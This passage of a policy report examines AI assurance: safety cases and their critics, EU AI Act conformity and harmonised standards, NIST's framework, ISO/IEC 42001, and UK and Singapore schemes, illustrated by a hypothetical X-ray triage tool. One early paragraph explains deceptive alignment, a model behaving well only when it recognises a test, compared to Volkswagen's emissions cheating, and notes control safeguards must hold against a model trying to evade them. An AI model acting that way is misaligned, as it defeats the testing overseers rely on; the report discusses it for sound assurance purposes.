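A safety requirement may not cover the harm that occurs. Bloomfield and Rushby trace accidents of modern aircraft to the safety requirements or the analysis behind them, and report that none came from a failure to check the system against those requirements. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the company had not dealt with the danger that a single faulty sensor could make the flight software push the nose down. The 2% requirement has a similar gap, because a tool that ranked every urgent X-ray correctly but took a day to do it would pass.

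The test may also differ from real use. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5–20% of the time after small changes in the requests' form that didn't change their meaning. A test with one fixed wording would have missed this. For the X-ray tool, the best protection is to draw the test cases at random from the hospital's own recent X-rays, including the blurred ones.

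That protection fails if the system can recognise a test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers worry that an AI model could learn to do something similar without being programmed to, appearing to share its developer's aims until it is in use. Feakins and colleagues use this problem, called deceptive alignment, as a case study. The sample-size formula assumes that test cases are a fair sample of real ones, so if the model behaved well only during tests, a million clean results would be no better than 149. This is a good reason to prefer control cases to inability cases for very capable models, though a control case also needs evidence that the safeguards work against a model that is trying to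 get round them.

Even a sound result stops applying when the developer changes the system. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after every material update and whenever the conditions of use change. If the X-ray developer released an update every month, each test would need 149 of the roughly 167 urgent cases the hospital sees each month. Reusing old cases would reduce the number of new ones needed, but the developer could adjust the tool, even unintentionally, until it did well on those particular X-rays. The hospital could share the testing with other hospitals or accept fewer updates.

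### Arguments built to confirm

People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of the method, and the debate often starts from her 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises the criticism that people who assume a system is safe look for supporting evidence and tend to ignore the rest. Leveson also objects to providing assurance after the fact.

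A British Nimrod military aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. According to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor, finding that they had created a "culture of paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern, and they respond by making the search for objections part of the case. The people writing the case have to look for "defeaters", reasons the argument might be wrong, and record each one with the reply to it. They can also write a countercase, a full argument for the opposite conclusion. Outside reviewers are a good defence too, but they tend to arrive near the end, so Bloomfield and Rushby want these checks at every step.

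Someone writing a countercase for the X-ray tool would argue that it misses more than 2% of urgent cases. They might look for hospitals with older machines, or ask whether the radiologists who labelled the test cases had already seen the tool's ranking. How well this tests the claim depends on how hard the writer tries to refute it. A developer who assigns the countercase to a junior employee the week before release will probably get a weak one, so it makes sense for the hospital or an independent assessor to choose the writer.

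Critics, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, have raised similar objections to safety cases for frontier AI. Greenblatt argues that writing them harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

The accident record has not settled the argument over safety cases. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* disputes this. In 2021 Habli, Alexander and Hawkins rejected the complaint that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but they took the risk of confirmation bias seriously. They added that, for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they work or are worth the cost.

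## How the European Union joins risk management to product conformity

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, combines risk management with product conformity. A company that develops a high-risk AI system (a "provider") must manage the system's risks and, before selling it, show that it meets the Act's requirements.

The duty to show conformity comes from product safety law. Since 1985, as the European Ombudsman explains, EU product laws have contained only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. For example, EU law requires toys for children under three to be too big to swallow, and the harmonised standard describes a small cylinder that no loose part may fit inside, which a toymaker can check in seconds.

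The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recognising faces, choosing job applicants and policing. Annex I lists existing product laws, and an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that falls under one of these laws and needs an outside conformity assessment. EU medical device law usually requires an outside assessment for software that informs diagnosis, so a developer who sold the X-ray tool in the EU would be the provider of a high-risk system.

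### What Article 9 leaves to the developer

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 9* describes risk management as a continuous process throughout the system's life. The process follows much the same cycle as ISO 14971, and the X-ray developer may run a single process for both. The provider must consider known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in normal use and foreseeable misuse.

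Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or through the information it supplies. The developer might therefore have to change the tool's cut-off, or warn hospitals that some urgent cases will go into the ordinary queue. The instructions could recommend a second reader, but Article 9 doesn't require anyone to hire one.

The remaining risk, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". Who judges this is not specified in this wording, but in practice the provider does, at least at first.

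Article 9 also requires some assurance. Providers must test their systems before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. They must set the thresholds in advance, but they decide what those thresholds are.

Suppose the X-ray developer chose a maximum miss rate of 5% instead of 2%. It could then support the claim with 95% confidence by testing the tool on 59 urgent X-rays without a miss, instead of 149. A tool that just met this threshold would miss 100 urgent cases a year at the hospital, and 25 patients would suffer serious harm instead of ten. A regulator could object that 5% is inappropriate for a triage tool, but the Act contains no figure that would settle the argument.

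### Quality management and the presumption

Risk management is one of 13 items in the quality management system that Article 17 requires. The others include procedures for designing and testing the AI system, handling data, monitoring the AI system after sale and reporting serious incidents. The provider also has to write down which managers and staff are responsible for each item. A small company can do this on a smaller scale, as long as its AI systems comply.

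These items describe how the organisation works, so an assessor can't learn the tool's miss rate from them, but should at least be able to tell from the test procedures where to look for it.

Harmonised standards are meant to set out how providers can meet these duties. The Commission has asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Using them is voluntary, but a provider that follows another standard or its own technical solution has to show that its approach satisfies the law.

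Once the European Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system which follows it meets the legal requirements. Under *Article 40*, this presumption of conformity applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". It also moves the burden of proof because, according to the Commission, a public authority that thinks the system breaks the law has to disprove its conformity. The Product Liability Directive and national law, not the presumption, decide who pays if a patient is harmed.

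### Why the Commission wanted new standards

ISO and the IEC had already published AI standards, and the Commission generally prefers international standards to new European ones. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), explains that the existing standards were unsuitable because they mostly protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. Insurance against lawsuits, for instance, protects an organisation's objectives but would not help satisfy Article 9.

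The JRC also objected that a document containing only guidance can't support a presumption of conformity, because it sets no definite requirements to conform to. That alone would rule out ISO 31000, which is a set of guidelines. The JRC wanted standards that cover a product's whole life and set requirements clear enough to verify. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, because it found that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system in the Act.

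The European draft on risk management still draws on ISO, but it follows ISO's tradition for products rather than its tradition for organisations. The draft takes its definitions of risk, hazard and residual risk from the ISO/IEC safety guide, and its definition of a risk management file from ISO 14971.

### One standard cited, one still in draft

The first standard to appear was EN 18286:2026, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), on quality management. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, works on AI with CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering. In the October 2025 draft, CEN defined quality as compliance with the regulatory requirements and noted that this differs from ISO 9001, the general quality standard, which also includes customers' expectations. The X-ray tool could therefore fully meet CEN's definition even if a hospital found it slow and irritating.

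EN 18286 has legal force. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had cited the standard in the Official Journal, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* overstates when it says that "this standard changes everything", because the standard is about how a provider organises its work.

Article 40 applies the presumption of conformity to the requirements for the system itself, which are in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 17, on quality management, is in Section 3. Amendments from 2026 mention a presumption for both sections, so lawmakers apparently believe it covers quality management too.

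The risk management standard, prEN 18228 (*AI Risk Management*), is still a draft, so the Commission hasn't cited it and it gives no presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC sent the draft to their members for comment in May 2026, and a standards catalogue lists publication for 30 March 2027.

The draft says that it "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only when it could lead to one of these. Interference with rights counts even if it causes no loss. If the X-ray developer looked at patients' records without their consent, the patients would suffer harm under this definition even if they never found out.

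Including rights makes risk harder to calculate. A hospital can compare ten serious injuries with four, but it is much less clear how to multiply the probability of a privacy violation by its severity. The draft also recognises absolute rights, which nobody may limit under any circumstances, so a criterion that allowed a few violations of such a right each year would be hard to defend. The draft has an annex on setting criteria for rights, and describes consulting affected people as a useful way to take different views into account.

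The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It defines acceptable risk by reference to the current values of society, as the ISO/IEC safety guide does, and leaves providers to work out what those values imply.

### What the presumption would certify

Suppose two developers offer the hospital a triage tool. One sets its criterion at ten serious harms a year and builds a tool that misses 2% of urgent cases, while the other sets its criterion at 25 and builds one that misses 5%. Each gives reasons for its criterion, tests against the threshold it chose, and keeps a complete file. If the final version of prEN 18228 resembles the draft and the Commission cites it, both could probably claim the presumption of conformity with Article 9.

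The presumption for the toy rests on a physical test that is the same for every manufacturer, whereas for the triage tools it would rest on evidence that each developer followed a prescribed process and met its own criterion. In this report's terms, that is assurance about risk management. It gives the hospital good reason to believe that somebody looked for the hazards and decided about them in an orderly way, but the hospital can't tell from it whether to expect ten seriously harmed patients or 25.

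The developer of the worse tool would still have to explain its higher miss rate. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and the draft requires them to take the state of the art into account. A regulator could cite the rival's 2% miss rate as evidence that 5% was avoidable, but only if a better tool existed and the regulator knew its miss rate. The regulator would also have to prove the case.

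The European Commission's Joint Research Centre wanted "strong assurance and documented evidence" that providers had identified and addressed all the relevant foreseeable risks. It also wanted providers to test whether their measures worked, but it accepted that standards might be unable to prescribe an accuracy threshold for every high-risk system.

### Who checks the developer

Most systems on the Annex III list never go to an outside assessor. Article 43 specifies which ones do. The assessor is usually a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products under EU law.

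| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Any other biometric system on the Annex III list | A notified body |
| All other Annex III uses, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing | The provider |
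| Product under a law in Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device | Whoever the product law requires |

If police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use a biometric system, a public market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

A provider that assesses its own system follows Annex VI, which law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements. It also checks that it designed, developed and monitors the system as the documentation describes. A company that sells software for screening job applicants can complete these steps without showing the documentation to anyone outside the company, unless an authority asks for it.

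More standards would lead to fewer outside assessments, because providers of biometric systems who follow them can assess themselves. The Commission hasn't yet cited any standard for the requirements these systems must meet, such as accuracy and human oversight. If that were still so when the rules took effect, and the Commission had issued no specifications of its own, every new biometric system on the list would have to go to an outside assessor. Self-assessment makes sense for toys, because a manufacturer and an outside laboratory will get the same result from the cylinder. The case for it is weaker when providers following the standard must judge for themselves what is acceptable.

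Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Manufacturers keep that option for products that contain high-risk AI only if they also apply standards or specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, adds that a manufacturer doesn't need a notified body merely because its product contains a high-risk AI system.

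Medical device law requires a notified body to assess the X-ray tool. Annex III also lists emergency patient triage systems, which providers assess themselves, but the amendments clarify that the product law's procedure takes priority if a system falls under both that law and Annex III.

Under Annex VII, parts of which apply to medical devices, the notified body examines the quality management system and can get full access to the developer's training and testing data. It may ask for more tests, and if the developer's tests don't satisfy it, it has to run its own. It can inspect the trained model only after other reasonable means have failed. It later conducts periodic audits. The hospital therefore gets an outside check of the miss rate, or at least of the evidence for it. The notified body could also refuse to accept 5% as an appropriate threshold, but it would have to justify the refusal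 by medical practice because the Act doesn't provide the grounds.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to the remaining Annex III uses without a new law. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

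### Dates that moved

The rules on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus*, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them by 16 months for Annex III uses and by a year for products:

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the delay. They said that standards, other guidance, national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were all behind schedule, and that keeping the original dates would have raised costs and put effective application of the rules at risk. The JRC had already reported in 2024 that drafting was slower than expected, partly because committees struggled to agree on what the standards should cover.

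The new schedule is still tight. If prEN 18228 comes out at the end of March 2027, the Commission will have about eight months to assess and cite it before the first deadline, and providers will need some of that time to apply it.

If the developer lawfully sells one copy of the X-ray tool before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A significant change to the design ends the exemption, which gives the developer a reason to put off improvements. A new version that missed fewer urgent cases might have to comply with the whole Act.

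Some of the requirements may never apply to the tool. By August 2027 the Commission has to specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, so that providers can skip the matching parts of the AI Act. Risk management for medical devices looks like an obvious candidate because the draft standard borrows so much from ISO 14971. The amendments went further for machinery, which now falls almost entirely under its own safety law. The Commission must add AI requirements to that law by August 2028.

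### A different choice for the largest models

The Act doesn't require conformity assessment for general-purpose AI models, even those with what it calls systemic risk, which are the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission's request for standards left these duties out, so providers have no harmonised standard to follow.

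The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) fills the gap. It is voluntary, and independent experts drafted it with help from companies, researchers and civil society groups. A provider that signs the Code writes a safety and security framework, which sets out how it will identify systemic risks and decide whether they are acceptable. For each risk, the provider normally defines its own tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, and must justify them. These tiers are much like the capability thresholds that frontier developers already used.

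The Code asks the provider to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to running its own evaluations. The provider can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early for suitable evaluators and couldn't find any. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The provider appoints the evaluators, and they don't issue a certificate.

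Assurance also appears inside the company. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the Commission department responsible for digital policy, describes four responsibilities that a provider has to assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The person responsible for risk assurance, perhaps the head of internal audit, tells the board whether the company's risk work is adequate. Keeping this job separate from risk ownership means the people who manage a risk aren't the only ones reporting on how well they manage it.

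Providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the burden of proof stays with them. Signing it doesn't bring a presumption of conformity, which the European Commission describes as unique to harmonised standards. The AI Act also doesn't require regular outside audits, unlike the Digital Services Act, which requires them for the largest online platforms. The Commission's AI Office supervises providers, mostly after release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

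There is a reasonable argument for starting with a code for frontier models rather than requiring the outside assessment that an X-ray tool needs before sale. A notified body needs requirements to assess against. For the X-ray tool it can draw on decades of medical device practice, but frontier models have no equivalent. A code is also easier to revise than a harmonised standard. The argument gets weaker the longer the EU goes without asking for standards.

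### Acceptable risk and trust

The EU presents the AI Act as a way to promote trustworthy AI. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that the EU conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. After reviewing research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, they concluded that the EU had adopted too simple an idea of trust and was overselling what the law could do. People might trust a system more or less than it deserves, whatever an expert has decided about its residual risk.

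The two triage tools would carry the same CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements, although one harms two and a half times as many people as the other. A patient who took the mark as a reason to trust a tool would have the same reason to trust either one. Another patient might trust neither, because nobody asked patients whether ten was acceptable.

Defenders of the Act's approach reply that requirements have to adapt to context. A maximum miss rate makes sense for a triage tool but has no obvious meaning for software that marks essays. Even among triage tools, the right figure depends on how quickly someone reads the ordinary queue. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* develops this view by interpreting acceptable residual risk through the principle of proportionality and the British ALARP test. On that reading, a provider's freedom is limited because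 it has to show that its decision was reasonable in the circumstances.

The wording of Article 9 only partly supports this reading. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the approach in the Commission's original proposal unworkable and backed European Parliament amendments that would have added reasonableness and cost-benefit considerations to the judgement. The final text limits the duty to risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce, but it requires reductions as far as "technically feasible" and doesn't mention cost. A developer who rejected an expensive improvement on ALARP grounds would be taking a legal risk.

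Differences in context are a good reason not to set one limit for all high-risk systems, but they don't justify letting each provider set its own. A standard for chest X-ray triage could fix a maximum miss rate for a stated waiting time, and two developers would then have to meet the same figure. The JRC noted that standards bodies were already working on accuracy standards for particular kinds of system, such as computer vision.

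But the members of a standards committee would then be deciding how many missed cases patients should accept, and the public can see little of how such committees work. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, addressed part of this problem by calling on the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

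## What NIST, ISO, the United Kingdom and Singapore chose

Outside the European Union, the best-known general frameworks for AI are voluntary. A hospital that wanted the X-ray tool might hear that its developer follows the American risk framework, holds an international certificate, hired a British assurance firm, or took part in a testing scheme in Singapore. All four could be true at once, but some would be far more useful than others for judging how many urgent cases the tool misses.

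### NIST leaves the limit to the organisation

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023, after Congress called for one in a 2020 law. The framework is voluntary, and NIST wrote it for organisations of every size and sector.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Its *AI RMF Core* chapter (2023) divides them into 72 outcomes that an organisation should aim for.

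"Govern" covers the whole organisation, including its policies, its training and who answers for decisions about risk. "Map" means understanding the setting. The hospital would write down who will use the X-ray tool, what benefits it expects, how likely and serious each harm is, and how much risk it will tolerate. It should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. "Measure" covers testing and monitoring. "Manage" means acting on the results, which includes deciding whether to use the tool, which risks to tackle first and who can switch it off.

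Organisations using the NIST framework can select the outcomes that suit them and take the functions in almost any order. NIST stresses that the framework is not a checklist. A developer that says it follows the framework may therefore have worked through all 72 outcomes or only a dozen.

NIST's opening chapter, *Framing Risk* (2023), combines the two older definitions of risk. As in ISO 31000, the consequences can be good or bad. NIST also counts harm to individuals, communities, society and the planet, so the serious harm to the ten patients counts even if it costs the hospital nothing.

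NIST defines risk tolerance more narrowly, as the organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". It also acknowledges that residual risk directly affects users and communities. The hospital therefore decides how much risk to accept, although its patients bear much of it.

NIST's framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because NIST considers acceptable risk highly dependent on context. It says organisations should follow any existing legal or sector limits and otherwise define a reasonable tolerance themselves. If severe harm is already occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk. NIST also concedes that a risk management framework may not be ready to use where nobody can yet specify a tolerance.

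Testing is a large part of NIST's framework, and the measure function accounts for 22 of the 72 outcomes. Organisations should test a system before they deploy it and regularly afterwards, in conditions similar to real use, and report how uncertain the results are. Experts who did not build the system, from inside or outside the organisation, should take part in regular assessments. One outcome, demonstrating that the residual risk does not exceed the organisation's tolerance, is assurance in the strict sense.

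But two hospitals can have different limits and both follow the framework. One that tolerates ten serious harms a year can approve the X-ray tool as it is, while one that tolerates only five would have to hire the second reader or reject the tool.

NIST also sets no minimum amount of evidence. Suppose a hospital tests the tool on 20 urgent X-rays and finds no misses. With 95% confidence, this rules out only miss rates above about 14%. A hospital that reports its uncertainty, as NIST recommends, would notice this, but it can decide for itself whether to test more X-rays.

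NIST does not issue certificates for its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). Modulos, which sells AI governance software, warns that any "NIST AI RMF certification" on offer is a private training certificate. The framework is voluntary, but some American states give it legal effect.

### A revision in progress

The framework will soon change, though perhaps not in ways that matter to the hospital. In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), released in July, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST seems likely to delete the outcomes on workforce diversity, and may also delete the one on the environmental impact of training models. The White House did not tell NIST to make the framework mandatory or to set a risk tolerance.

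NIST's web page for its *AI Risk Management Framework* described version 1.0 as under revision in June 2026, and no new version had appeared by early December. NIST has also been writing "profiles", which adapt the framework to one subject. It published a profile on generative AI in July 2024. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile, which is meant to point operators towards specific practices.

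The name of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a little uncertain, because on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* (2026) that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which the agency updated the day after the order, still lists the framework under its original name.

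### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a summary from a software architecture project, describes the standard and NIST's framework as complementary, and says that organisations seeking certification frequently use NIST's framework for the risk assessment the standard requires. NIST publishes a table that matches the parts of the two frameworks.

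To get certified, the X-ray developer first decides which parts of its business the management system covers. It writes an AI policy, sets objectives and assigns responsibilities. It assesses the risks to those objectives and, separately, the effects its AI systems could have on individuals, groups and society. It then compares its safeguards with an annex of 38 controls and has to justify leaving any out. Once the management system is running, the developer audits itself, reports to top management and corrects any problems it finds.

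One of the 38 controls requires the developer to define how it will test its AI systems and which criteria it will use. An outside auditor can therefore ask for the X-ray tool's test plan and check whether staff followed it. But the developer sets the plan's limit on misses, much as it would under the AI Act, and that limit may be higher than the hospital's 2%.

The certificate may remain valid even if the tool's miss rate exceeds the developer's own limit. Suppose the limit is 2% and monitoring shows a miss rate of 3%. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the developer to notice the failure, deal with the consequences and address the cause. Doing so promptly would give the auditor good evidence that the management system works. At that miss rate, 15 patients a year would be seriously harmed, but that harm alone would not show that the developer had broken the standard.

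The auditor may also never look at the X-ray tool. Auditors of management systems work from samples, because they can't read every record. If the developer sells ten AI products and the auditor examines the files for two chosen at random, the X-ray tool has an 80% chance of being left out.

The certificate is still useful to the hospital. It means an outsider has found that named people at the developer are responsible for its AI, consider the effects on patients, and have a procedure for handling failures. This matters most after the sale, when the hospital reports a fault and needs someone to act on it. But the hospital has to ask for the test results to learn the miss rate.

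Under the general rules for certifiers, a company may not put the mark for a certified management system on a product or its packaging, or use it in any way that suggests the product itself conforms. The X-ray developer could display the mark on its website as long as nobody would read it as a statement about the tool.

BSI certifies organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 and sells a separate service that examines AI systems. The UK government describes this service as independent verification that a system performs as intended, based on an assessment of its algorithms, models and datasets. A hospital that sees BSI's name in a sales brochure should check whether the developer bought the certification or the system examination.

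### Who may issue the certificate

A certificate's reliability also depends on the competence of the people who issue it. In July 2025, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems.

Under the general standard, a certifier has to be impartial and can't act as a consultant on the management systems it certifies. It carries out the first audit in two stages, returns at least once a year, and recertifies the organisation every three years. The people who did the audit can't decide whether to grant the certificate.

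ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI. The certifier needs staff who understand AI technology and its risks as well as auditing, and it has to allow enough audit time for the organisation and what it does with AI. An auditor who knew only about management systems, for example, might accept a test report with a miss rate of 1%, while one who understood machine learning would ask whether the developer had trained the tool on the X-rays used in the test.

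Accreditation bodies can use both standards to judge certifiers. In September 2025 UKAS, the British accreditation service, was still piloting accreditation for certifiers that use ISO/IEC 42001. Until accreditation is routine, a buyer has good reason to ask who, if anyone, accredited the certifier, as well as who issued the certificate.

### Britain tries to build a profession

The British government wants AI assurance to grow as an industry. In its roadmap of September 2025, it counted 524 companies in the market, which employed an estimated 12,500 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The government expects that contribution to reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption. This would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years, so the forecast is best read as an ambition.

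The UK government acknowledged that it did not know how good these companies' services were. Certificates in AI assurance skills existed, but no organisation accredited by UKAS issued them. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report which found that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm.

The hospital hires an assurance firm because it can't judge the X-ray tool, but it can't judge the firm either. The government considered three ways to help customers in this position.

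The first was to certify or register individual professionals. The person who tests the X-ray tool, for example, would have to show that they know how many urgent cases a test needs. Employers could then show customers that their staff are qualified, and people who want to enter the field would know which training to take. But certification depends on courses and qualifications, many of which don't exist yet.

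Another option was to certify the processes that firms use, such as a bias audit or a performance test. Customers would know what to expect, and certificates based on international standards might help British firms sell abroad. But firms often combine several processes in a service made for one customer, so it would be hard to decide what to certify. Certification also makes it harder to switch to a better method. The roadmap cites the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval took six months to a year on average and many firms stayed out because of the cost.

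The government also considered accrediting the firms themselves, but assurance firms do such different kinds of work that it would be difficult to write general requirements for all of them. The government concluded that accredited certification of a firm's management system might be the most feasible option for now. This would give customers evidence that the firm is well run, but not that its tests are sound.

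The government chose to start with people because it judged the market too immature for the other two routes. Its other reason for rejecting process certification was that certifying a method could suggest a consensus among experts that doesn't exist. That is a fair reason, but it also counts against certifying people. If experts disagree about the right way to audit an AI system, an examiner can't easily mark answers about it. A code of ethics is easier to write at this stage because it could, for instance, forbid fees that depend on the result without settling any question about methods.

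The roadmap did not cover certification of AI products. If the whole plan succeeded, the hospital could hire a certified professional with more confidence, but it would still have to choose the miss rate and commission the test.

The professional would also need access to the tool. Assurance firms told the government that customers often withhold information because it is commercially sensitive or because they don't know what the assessor needs. How much access the assessor needs depends on the claim. To measure the X-ray tool's miss rate, the assessor needs its rankings for a set of independently labelled X-rays, but not its inner workings. To check whether the developer trained the tool on those X-rays, the assessor also needs the training records. An assessor who gets only the documentation can't check either claim directly.

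### The consortium's first year

The government chose a consortium to lay the foundations, and it launched in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for IT, chairs it, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) from techUK, the technology industry's trade association. BCS had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals. The National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute lead the work on measurement and innovation, and techUK runs the industry advisory group.

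In its first year the consortium has to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills needed for different assurance jobs, and list the information that assurers need from their clients. If the year runs from the launch, all three are due around June 2027. A certification scheme would come later, probably starting with AI auditors. At the launch, techUK said the field had no agreed skills framework and no professional body to uphold standards, and that practitioners were largely working things out for themselves.

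The industry's role is useful because companies know what records they keep and which requests would be impractical. But techUK represents companies that build and use AI, so businesses that assurers will examine are helping to decide what assurers should see. The list of information needs will be a good test of this arrangement, because if it omits the training records for a tool like the hospital's, assurers will find it harder to argue for them later.

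The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, aimed mainly at highly capable AI systems, with applications due to open in spring 2026.

### Singapore tests whole applications

Singapore started by developing tests for AI, unlike Britain, which focused first on the people who do the testing. In 2022 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched AI Verify, a testing framework with open-source software that companies can run on their own systems. It combines technical tests, such as whether a model treats different groups fairly, with checks on how the company developed and manages the system, and produces a report for the company. AI Verify does not set an ethical standard that systems must pass, and the result is a self-assessment if the company runs it alone.

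IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to have outside specialists test generative AI applications that organisations were already using or preparing to use. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, 17 organisations submitted applications for testing, and each worked with one or two of 16 specialist testing firms. Some chose their own testers, and the foundation matched others with testers. About half of the 33 organisations and testing firms were based in Singapore. The foundation's event summary, *AI Assurance Roundtable*, reports more than 100 individual participants from ten industries.

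AI Verify Foundation wanted to test whole applications because most work on AI testing looked only at the models inside them. It said that the acceptable amount of error depends on the use, so a clinical application needs a stricter limit than a customer service chatbot. It also said that an application has more places to fail than the model alone, because someone has to connect the model to existing data and software.

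The X-ray tool shows why the second reason matters, although it wasn't part of the pilot and isn't generative AI. Suppose the model misses 1% of the urgent X-rays it receives, which is within the 2% limit. If the hospital's image software also fails to pass on 1.5% of X-rays, and these stay in the ordinary queue, the whole application misses about 2.5% of urgent cases. That would mean about 50 missed cases a year instead of 20, but a test of the model alone would show nothing wrong.

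The main practical finding was that testing still needed a lot of human work. In a report carried by EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, IMDA and the foundation called human experts essential at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results. That finding dates from spring 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, so testers may now be able to automate more of the work, though someone who knows the hospital would still have to decide which failures matter.

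The pilot is better evidence about how to test applications than about how well they work. Its participants volunteered, and almost all the applications were already in use, mostly with people checking the output, so the 17 cases can't show how often generative AI fails in ordinary businesses. The foundation published all 17 as case studies in May 2025, and testers can learn from them what they need to ask.

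IMDA also drafted a starter kit of voluntary guidelines for testing applications. *What's next?*, from the AI Verify Foundation, lists four risks that the kit covers: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. If a hospital used generative AI to draft X-ray reports, hallucination would cover a finding that the model invented. It is less clear that any of the four covers a real finding that the model left out, which is the failure a hospital worries about most in triage. A team that tested only for these four risks might miss such omissions.

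The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. According to the OECD's catalogue of national AI policies, the sandbox's aims include informing new testing standards and supporting a viable assurance market. Singapore's goal is close to Britain's, but it takes the steps in the opposite order, with firms gaining experience of testing before anyone decides what qualifications a tester should have.

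### The five approaches compared

Of the four voluntary approaches, a test like those Singapore arranged would bring the hospital closest to knowing the miss rate, because an outside firm examines the application itself. The hospital would still have to specify the 2% limit and make sure the test included enough urgent cases. The table adds a fifth approach, the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which is the only one that will bind developers by law.

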